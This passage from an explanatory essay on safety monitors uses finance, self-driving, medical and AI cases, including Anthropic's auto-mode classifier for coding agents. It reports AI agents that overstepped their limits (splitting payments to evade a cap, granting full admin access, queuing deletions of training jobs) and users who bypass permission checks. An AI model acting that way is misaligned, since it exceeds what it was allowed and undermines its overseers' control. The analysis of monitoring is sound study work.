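| **Sent to the selling algorithm** | 284 | $189bn |
| **Suspended during selling** | 242 | $163bn |
| **Still active when the trader cancelled** | 42 | About $25bn |

Automatic controls suspended most of the orders during the selling, but the staff who should have noticed the problem did not. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

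The trader had found the error without their help and cancelled the basket at 09:10. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4bn of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48m.

#### The missing hard block

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4bn by the time of the London trade. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire basket.

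A $4bn limit is nearly 70 times the sale the trader intended, so it would rarely block ordinary work. The mistaken basket was 111 times the limit. A hard block can therefore be very lenient and still catch the worst errors, and a lenient block is much easier to accept than a strict one.

London's existing hard blocks checked each order separately. They removed the largest orders, but 291 smaller ones still added up to $196bn. The AI agents in *EAIR* got past their quarterly cap the same way, by making payments that were each within the limit. London also had a hard block on any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that did not go through the algorithms. The FCA found that this block too would have stopped the whole basket if it had covered orders that did.

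The two regulators give different numbers for the hard blocks. The FCA describes two hard-block rules, one for value and one for the number of shares, and counts 58 orders that broke at least one of them. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block warnings among the 711. The simplest explanation, which neither regulator states, is that seven orders broke both rules and each produced two warnings.

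The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling. Together the fines exceeded the firm's loss on the trade.

#### How overriding became routine

Citigroup already had evidence that its soft blocks were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks in this order-entry system. Three months later, a trader on the same desk closed a warning window and sent orders with the wrong price limits. The warning was accurate, but the trader said the window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits.

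People who often see warnings about minor problems learn to close the window. The 2022 design also made overriding easier than reading, since one click dismissed hundreds of warnings and reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. The FCA criticised both features. However, a better window might not have been enough, because the last confirmation correctly showed the basket's remaining value and the trader still approved a sale more than 3,000 times larger than intended.

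Some limits had also become looser. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 trade. On the day of the trade, the control suspended only eight orders. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, advises firms to make sure that limits return to their earlier values after temporary changes.

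On another Citigroup system, which quotes prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes were increases, and the traders did not know they needed approval. Even so, for more than a year traders could change a limit that was meant to constrain them.

Within two weeks of the mistaken sale, Citigroup introduced a $4bn hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit for a single order from $2bn to $250m and returned the price control to 5%.

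### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system, Uber's system and the employee could each have applied the brakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated why none of them did so in time, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes both technical choices and poor supervision.

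Volvo's emergency braking switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo gave two engineering reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module could not prioritise between conflicting commands from the two systems.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But when a British research centre recreated the crash on a closed track with a moving dummy, the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

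#### The one-second delay

Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

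Even then the car did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay for emergencies that required hard braking. The company was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, which Uber called "action suppression", the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The employee could also take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

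After the delay, the system braked if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow down gradually, rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration per second. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph under that limit, or about 16 mph under the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted afterwards. Several measures that each made sudden braking less likely together left the system with little ability to respond to a real emergency.

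The designers of the F-16's Auto GCAS also put avoiding nuisance activations ahead of preventing collisions and made the system wait before acting. But Auto GCAS waits only while a full recovery is still possible, then carries out the recovery without the pilot. Uber's delay could use up the time needed to stop, and its system relied on a person to intervene as the fallback.

#### Relying on the driver

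The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

It also held that Uber had contributed by failing to plan for such inattention. Research in aviation and industry has repeatedly found that people are bad at watching automated systems for failures, and get worse when failures are rare. This employee had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the staff in each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the employee, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed such recordings.

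Uber had disabled one safeguard and delayed another, assuming that the driver would be paying attention, but it rarely checked whether drivers were. It also trained drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, but such an instruction does not keep somebody alert through hours of uneventful driving.

After the crash Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resolved the conflict with Volvo's braking by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that both systems could run together. It also phased out the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. However, it tested this change only at up to 25 mph, and the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph, so the result does not show that Uber could have removed the delay safely at that higher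 speed.

### Users who work without checks

Users of AI coding agents can often decide whether a monitor is active. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 0.2% were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands is better evidence that people stop reading the prompts.

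Users are more willing to disagree with Claude when it asks them to approve a plan for a task, and they reject 39% of these plans. Plans give people more to object to than single commands do, and users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. But the difference suggests that the number of small requests is part of the problem.

Many users have found ways to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% whose rules allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with such permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

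Other users switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. The figures do not show how much risk this creates, because some of these sessions may run on disposable machines where an agent can do little damage, while others may have access to a company's live database.

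Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself in "yolo" mode, which turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. The researchers argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users give the agent full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they do not understand.

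#### How fewer interruptions can prevent more harm

A monitor prevents harm only in the sessions where it is running. If it catches a share r of dangerous actions and users leave it on in a share u of sessions, it catches

u × r

of all dangerous actions, provided that these are equally common in every session.

The strict setting of Anthropic's classifier caught about 93% of overreaching actions in the company's tests, and the lenient setting caught 83%. Suppose users bypassed the strict setting in 25% of sessions because of its many false blocks, and the lenient one in only 5%. The strict setting would then catch 70% of all overreaching actions and the lenient one 79%. The lenient setting would still catch more as long as users bypassed it in fewer than about 16% of sessions.

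These bypass rates are assumptions. Anthropic's 25% describes how people used Claude Code before auto mode became the default, so it does not show how often they would bypass either setting of the classifier. Some supporting evidence comes from Gusto, a payroll software company that adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one denial, which Anthropic presents as a sign that the monitor is useful without slowing people down. The biggest gap in the argument is that nobody has published a comparison of how often users bypassed the checks before and after a change of monitor.

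A monitor that interrupts less often may also attract people who used to review every command carefully, and switching to it can make them less safe. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Who controls the limits in finance

A Claude Code user can leave auto mode even when the mode has a hard block. Letting users leave is easier to justify when they would bear most of the damage themselves than when it would fall on others. In stock trading, a customer's faulty program can bankrupt the broker it trades through and disrupt the whole market, so US law does not let the customer decide whether to have a monitor.

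Customers generally have to trade on an exchange through a broker that is a member. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers with fast trading programs use the broker's identification code and send orders directly to the exchange. In the most extreme arrangement, called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders first. The broker was legally responsible for them but might not know about them, and had no way to stop them. Some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. Customers liked direct access because it was faster and cheaper and helped keep their strategies secret.

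The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with a program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720m. Monitoring that starts after the trade is too slow to prevent this, so the rule requires checks before an order reaches the market.

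The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset limit on total credit or capital. The controls must also reject orders that exceed reasonable limits on price or size, either one by one or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. Citigroup's London desk lacked a check on totals, but this US rule did not govern its European trades.

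These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who wants to trade faster cannot raise the limit or turn the check off. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out. The first broker remains responsible. According to SEC staff guidance summarised by the National Law Review, a broker can also use another company's software if it investigates the software properly and keeps exclusive control. FINRA has since found firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and some that were unsure what their own limits were.

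The rule also makes senior people answerable for the monitor. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

#### Knight Capital

The rule had been in effect for more than 18 months when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the firm's order router sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares. The firm ended up with about $3.5bn of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15bn of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460m, according to the SEC's findings as quoted by Courthouse News.

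The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once it had bought or sold enough shares. According to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight had moved the function that counted the shares out of the router's old code and never retested that code. When Knight later updated the router, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no other technician checked. That server ran the old code and kept sending orders because it could not detect when it had filled a customer's order.

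Knight had direct control over its router, so exclusive control is not enough to make a monitor effective. The SEC (2013) found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards to stop the orders and had not adequately reviewed whether its controls worked. A working limit on the firm's total exposure, checked before each order, should have rejected further orders early in those 45 minutes, whatever had gone wrong inside the router, because it would not have depended on the router's own count of what it had bought and sold.

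In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12m. That was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so the fine can have added little to its incentive to improve its controls. Knight already had a strong financial interest and a legal duty to prevent the accident, but neither led anyone to test the old code.

Citigroup had a similar failure in 2021. In January, its equities business asked technicians to turn off some checks in its order router that duplicated checks elsewhere. Because of a software bug, this also turned off the control against duplicate orders. In May, the router began generating about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it produced more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before the employees monitoring the algorithm did, because the control that should have alerted them was off.

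A monitor switched off by accident produces the same record as one with nothing to block. To tell them apart, a firm has to send the monitor an order it should reject. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that Citigroup had been testing its trading systems one at a time and had not followed an order through all of them. Doing so could have exposed gaps between the systems' controls.

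## Why a correct veto earns little credit, and how its value can be measured

Even a monitor that is switched on and makes correct decisions leaves little evidence of its value. When it blocks a harmful action, the harm never happens, so nobody can point to it, but the person waiting notices the delay at once.

Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, illustrate it with bail decisions, where the court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge grants bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare software with its loan officers. Repayment data showed who was right when an officer approved a loan that the software would have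 refused, but there was no such data when an officer refused a loan that the software would have approved, because the loan was never made.

Similarly, a company that follows up every action its monitor allows can count the misses. But it cannot sort the vetoes into correct ones and false blocks, so it cannot calculate either error rate.

### A quarter in which a useful monitor looks like a cost

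Suppose a company's coding agents propose 50,000 actions in a quarter, 50 of them harmful. The monitor blocks 45 of the harmful actions and 200 harmless ones. Each veto delays somebody by ten minutes, and each harmful action that goes ahead takes 20 hours to repair.

| | Amount | Visible to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| **Vetoes** | 245 | Yes |
| **Delay caused by vetoes** | 41 hours | Yes |
| **Misses** | 5 | Yes, if somebody notices the harm |
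| **Repairs after misses** | 100 hours | Yes |
| **Harmful actions blocked** | 45 | No |
| **Repairs avoided** | 900 hours | No |

The monitor saves the company about 860 hours. But a manager who sees only the visible entries will conclude that it wasted 41 hours and failed five times.

If the agents had proposed no harmful actions, the monitor would have prevented no incidents, but its record would look better, with about 200 vetoes, 33 hours of delay and no failures. A manager comparing the two records could easily keep this monitor instead of the one that prevented 45 incidents.

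### How pressure for output crowds out prevention

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from what an engineer at a car company told the two MIT researchers. The paper draws on a decade of research, including more than a dozen in-depth case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. It covers maintenance and process improvement, where people must decide, as with a veto, whether to interrupt work now to avoid a problem later. A supervisor at a car company described team leaders who had to meet a target for finished parts. Even when 20% of their output was scrap, they would not stop the line to fix the cause, because they would then miss the target.

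Repenning and Sterman explain such behaviour with a feedback loop they call the *capability trap*. When output falls short of a target, managers press staff to produce more. Staff work longer hours until they have no more to give, then take time from maintenance, training and improvement. Output rises immediately, because neglected equipment takes a while to deteriorate. Later, breakdowns and defects increase, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure.

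The loop can also run the other way, with prevention reducing breakdowns and freeing time for more prevention. But that takes patience, because output falls at first, while machines are stopped for maintenance, and rises only later.

Managers may not realise they are in the trap, because the pressure seems to work. In one of the researchers' examples, staff need to do six more hours of productive work a week. They find two by cutting breaks and other idle time, and four by cutting improvement work. The manager sees the six extra hours but not the lost improvement work, and so overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When performance later declines, the manager is likely to blame the staff.

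Promotions then reinforce the habit. Companies in the trap reward people who rescue late projects or keep a failing line running, while someone who prevented the crisis has no rescue to show. The rescuers rise to senior positions and favour others like themselves.

#### Evidence from Du Pont and BP

In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team there built a simulation of the capability trap and turned it into a game. Players who cut planned maintenance saved money at first but later had more breakdowns.

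At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants that did not adopt it, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%. The comparison suggests that prevention helped, but Repenning and Sterman do not report that plants were assigned to the programme at random, so those that adopted it may already have had better managers.

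BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. A manager who judged the programme at that point would probably have cancelled it, but the refinery's managers had seen the same pattern in the game and kept going. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, but the programme began three years after the first figure, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

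Success also made Du Pont's prevention programme vulnerable. One team member predicted that as soon as problems became less frequent, the company would move people to other work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost cuts later limited the programme's expansion.

It is less clear how far the theory applies beyond factories. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, proposes that it also explains failures in foster care, public transport and health care, but acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from manufacturing and petrochemicals.

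### The Therac machines

Vetoes can prevent harm for years without anyone noticing. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was involved in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which patients received massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that an earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop the machine from operating in an unsafe state. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25 and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. It also reused some of the Therac-20's software.

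One fault in the software appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The software had set some parts of the machine for one mode and some for the other. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

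The Therac-20 had the same fault as the Therac-25. At a University of Chicago radiation centre, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. After hearing about the Therac-25, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented with the unusual ways students edited the settings and found that certain sequences triggered the bug, as Leveson and Turner recount. Patients were in no danger because the protective circuits had stopped the beam from turning on. Until then, these correct vetoes had looked like the failures of an unreliable machine.

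Leveson and Turner note that companies were coming to see hardware backups as not worth the expense, or were putting too much faith in software. They do not report that AECL dropped the interlocks because the Therac-20 had a clean record. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

Nobody could have told from the Therac-20's injury record whether its software was safe or its interlocks were compensating for software faults. Investigating why its fuses blew would have shown which. AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors.

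### Regulators accused of blocking too much

Not every organisation undervalues vetoes. If a drug regulator approves a dangerous medicine, doctors may be able to identify the patients it harms, and politicians will ask who approved it, but if the regulator refuses or delays a good medicine, the patients it would have helped may never hear of it. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) say it refuses too often for this reason.

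*FDA Drug Approval* (1980), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, offers some support for this. Of 132 applications submitted in 1975, the FDA had approved 69 by May 1979, after an average of about 20 months. Of 14 important drugs the auditors examined, 13 had been available in another country before the United States. Propranolol, an advance in treating high blood pressure, reached British patients more than seven years before American patients. The auditors listed intense scrutiny from Congress and consumers among the causes of delay, along with the FDA's conservative approach, unclear guidelines and incomplete applications.

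The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* cites an economist's estimate that stricter rules introduced in 1962 reduced the number of new drugs each year by about 60%. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026) argues that when the FDA disagrees with its scientific advisers, it refuses drugs far more often than it approves them. Both organisations campaign for less regulation, and neither claim shows how many of the missing drugs would have worked.

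In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) apply a version of the cost rule to clinical trials. The conventional standard allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. They calculated which standard would minimise the combined expected harm from wrong approvals and wrong refusals. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, the best figure was 27.9%, so the usual standard is far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so the usual standard is too lenient.

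The FDA has also been criticised at different times for delaying drugs and for approving them. *Regulatory Concerns Fuel Hunger in Congress for FDA Reform* (2008) reports that during the HIV epidemic, patients and doctors who needed new drugs protested against slow approvals, and Congress passed reforms. By 2008, it adds, the prevailing mood favoured avoiding risk. At a Senate hearing in 2016, the mother of a boy with a fatal muscle disease urged the FDA to approve a drug for it (Brennan, 2016, *Congressional Hearings Focus on Compassionate Use, FDA Issues*). Later, congressional investigators criticised the FDA for approving the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm despite doubtful evidence that it worked (findings summarised in Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Interactions with Industry Under Scrutiny*).

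#### What decides the direction of the bias

Suppose the person who decides takes the blame for a share k of the delay cost c of each veto, and for a share m of the loss L from each miss. Nobody can tell a correct veto from a false block, so the blame for delay applies to every veto. For an action with a probability p of harm, this person does better by blocking when pmL > kc, or

p > (k/m) × (c/L)

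When L is much larger than c, the best threshold for everyone together is about c/L, and the decision-maker's own threshold is about k/m times that. A decision-maker who bears a larger share of the cost of delay than of missed harm (k larger than m) will veto too rarely. An example is a team that bears all the delay but only a tenth of the harm. If k is smaller than m, the decision-maker will veto too often.

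For example, suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a delay, so the right threshold is about 1%. An official who takes the blame for all the harm but only a twentieth of the delay will prefer a threshold of 0.05%. An organisation can change k and m through pay contracts and other means, but it first needs a way to measure the harm its vetoes prevent.

### Ways to measure prevented harm

The value of a monitor over a period is

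H × r × L − cost of vetoes

where H is the number of harmful actions proposed, r is the share the monitor blocks and L is the average loss from each one that goes ahead. In the quarterly example, that is 50 × 0.9 × 20 hours, minus 41 hours. The company knows the cost of vetoes, but has to estimate the other three figures.

#### Seeded tests

A *seeded test* inserts a known danger into normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of real passengers' bags. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a test.

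In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, so the scores are a useful measure. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images.

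The projected images may be too easy to spot because some look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. They may also come to recognise images they have seen before, which is one possible reason scores at the airport rose over the four years.

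As scores approached the maximum, good screeners also became harder to distinguish from average ones. A moderately reliable ranking required 93 tests per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last.

High scores at one airport do not rule out poor security elsewhere. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that in 2015, US government auditors without special training got weapons and fake explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspector general, Roth, told a Senate committee that the results of a later round are classified, so outsiders cannot easily check whether security has improved.

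Apollo Research ran seeded tests on auto mode by inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. Software can run thousands of such tests cheaply, so sample size is less of a problem than at an airport, but realism still matters. Even realistic seeded tests estimate only r, not H, the number of real dangers. A monitor that catches 95% of seeded attacks has little value if real ones never occur.

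#### Replaying blocked actions

A company can also run a blocked action in a sandbox that contains a copy of its systems. If the agent tried to delete old branches, the replay would show which branches disappeared and whether they held work that existed nowhere else. This comes closer than other methods to showing what would have happened without the veto.

But the copy does not include the people who use the real system, so a replay cannot show whether a colleague still needed a branch, or whether the user would have quickly noticed the mistake and restored the branch from a backup. Replays work best for technical damage, and poorly for actions such as sending an email, where the harm depends on how somebody reacts. A bank or space agency cannot replay a refused loan or a cancelled launch at all.

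#### Random second review

Another method is to give independent reviewers a random sample of decisions without telling them what the monitor decided. Medical researchers face a similar problem when treatment decisions prevent them from observing whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates for such patients and treats those estimates as imperfect guesses.

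The sample has to be random, because a company that reviews only the vetoes users complain about will find mostly false blocks. Even with a random sample, reviewers may share the monitor's blind spots or disagree with each other, as Turan's simulated reviewers did.

Second review is also much better at checking vetoes than at finding harmful actions that the monitor allowed. In the quarterly example, reviewers could check all 245 vetoes in a few days and find about 45 correct ones. But only five of the 49,755 allowed actions were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably include none. Reviewers are more likely to find harmful actions if they sample more heavily from those the monitor nearly blocked, but they would then overlook the ones it rated as safe.

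#### Comparing outcomes

The most direct evidence of a monitor's value comes from comparing the harm with and without it, or under two different monitors. If the company assigns these conditions at random, it does not need to know what would have happened had each vetoed action gone ahead. D'Amour explains a proof of this by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied bail decisions.

Suppose two large groups of sessions each produce 50,000 proposed actions. A strict monitor makes 245 vetoes and misses five harmful actions, while a lenient one makes 60 vetoes and misses 20. Because sessions are assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of harmful proposals. The strict monitor missed 15 fewer, so it must have made 15 more correct vetoes. It made 185 more vetoes in total, so the other 170 were false blocks. The company can then decide, without labelling any vetoes, whether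 preventing 15 incidents is worth 170 false blocks.

The calculation assumes that the monitor does not change what the agent proposes. In practice, agents replan after a veto, and their next proposal may be safer or more dangerous. Comparing total harm per task avoids this problem, but the company then cannot tell how many vetoes were correct.

The trial must also be large if the harm is rare. If serious harm occurs in one session in 1,000 without the monitor and half as often with it, a trial needs about 47,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company may be unwilling to leave some users unprotected, in which case it can compare two monitors instead.

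Without a trial, researchers can sometimes use existing differences in strictness. Some judges release more defendants than others, so researchers can learn from the lenient judges' cases what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have held. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method based on this. A company whose teams use different monitor settings could make a similar comparison if the teams do comparable work.

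### How strong Anthropic's evidence is

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions measures outcomes in real work, unlike its experiment with paid testers. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

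However, the percentages are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and they cover only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, along with 149 harmless ones in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions it flagged or what share of all sessions they were, so readers cannot rule out that harmless flagged sessions explain the difference.

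The comparison is also hard to interpret because users choose which mode to use. Some review high-stakes changes by hand, as Anthropic advises. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode to work on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however good the review is. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it cannot show how much of the gap auto mode caused.

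Anthropic could have learned more from the August change of default by introducing it for a random half of accounts first. It could then have compared the harm in all sessions from each half, whichever mode people chose.

Anthropic also describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. Two are the attempts to publish an internal report on a public site and to grant full administrative control when asked for read-only billing access. In the third, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. These cases show that the monitor can stop serious mistakes. The deletions would have done damage directly, whereas the excessive access would have done damage only if somebody had later misused it. Anthropic chose which incidents to publish, so they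 do not show how often such vetoes occur or how many false blocks accompanied them.

A count of denials is even weaker evidence. Vorwerck calls the denials in about 10% of Gusto's sessions "evidence the classifier is doing real work". But at the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto's figure could therefore arise without any dangerous actions. One Gusto engineer said the denials he saw made sense, which suggests that at least some were correct. To estimate how many, Gusto would need independent reviewers to label a random sample of them.

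## When a risk manager's veto works

At banks, a trader or loan officer often proposes an investment and a risk manager approves or refuses it. The bank sets both employees' pay, so it can change how much each gains from an approval. Economists have used mathematical models to work out when this arrangement leads to better investments, and when pay, careers or competition make it fail. These results follow from the models' assumptions, not from measurements of real banks.

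### Why one employee cannot do both jobs

*Why Risk Managers?* (Kishore, 2018) explains that banks need risk managers because they cannot cheaply pay traders to choose prudently. After choosing an investment, a trader still has to work on it, for example by monitoring a borrower, and the bank cannot see how hard he works. The cheapest way to make him work is a bonus paid only if the result is very good, but that bonus also rewards gambling.

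Suppose he can choose between these two projects:

| Return | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% chance | 40% chance |
| **50** | 80% chance | 20% chance |
| **100** | 20% chance | 40% chance |
| **Average return** | 60 | 50 |

If he shirks, he saves effort worth 1, but the highest return becomes ten percentage points less likely and the other two each become five points more likely. A bonus of 10 for the highest return is just enough to make him work. With that bonus, he expects to earn 2 from the safe project and 4 from the risky one, so he picks the risky one, even though it returns 10 less on average.

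A flat salary would remove his temptation to gamble, but also his reason to work. The bank could instead add a bonus for the middle return. He would then lose less by shirking, so the top bonus would have to rise too. The cheapest bonuses that make him work and leave him no reason to gamble are 4 for the middle return and 12 for the highest. He then expects 5.6 from either project, and the safe project costs the bank 3.6 more in pay than before. Kishore shows that a bank in this position will tolerate some bad gambles, because preventing all of them costs too much.

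With two employees, the trader keeps the simple bonus of 10, and the risk manager decides which project may go ahead. The risk manager does no work on the project afterwards, so the bank can pay him what he could earn elsewhere, without a large bonus. In the example, the bank gains if it can hire him for less than 3.6. Kishore finds that splitting the jobs can benefit the bank even if the risk manager's information is slightly worse than the trader's.

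This assumes that pay cannot vary with the riskiness of the chosen project. Kishore defends the assumption by arguing that banks sign contracts before they know which investments will come up, and that the risks of complex products are hard to verify. If the bank could pay extra for choosing the safe project, the additional cost in the example would fall from 3.6 to 2. That would weaken the case for a separate risk manager, though it could still hold where the bank needs large bonuses to make people work.

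### Why a chief executive may ignore the warning

Risk managers can often veto individual investments, but Kishore notes that on a bank's overall strategy they mostly advise the chief executive, who can ignore them.

One reason to ignore a risk manager is that he may be too cautious. If he dislikes uncertain pay and the bank cannot afford his full wage after the worst result, the bank can employ him more cheaply on terms that lead him to recommend the safe project too often. Concern for his reputation can have the same effect, because a risky project may reveal his poor judgment, whereas a safe one will not.

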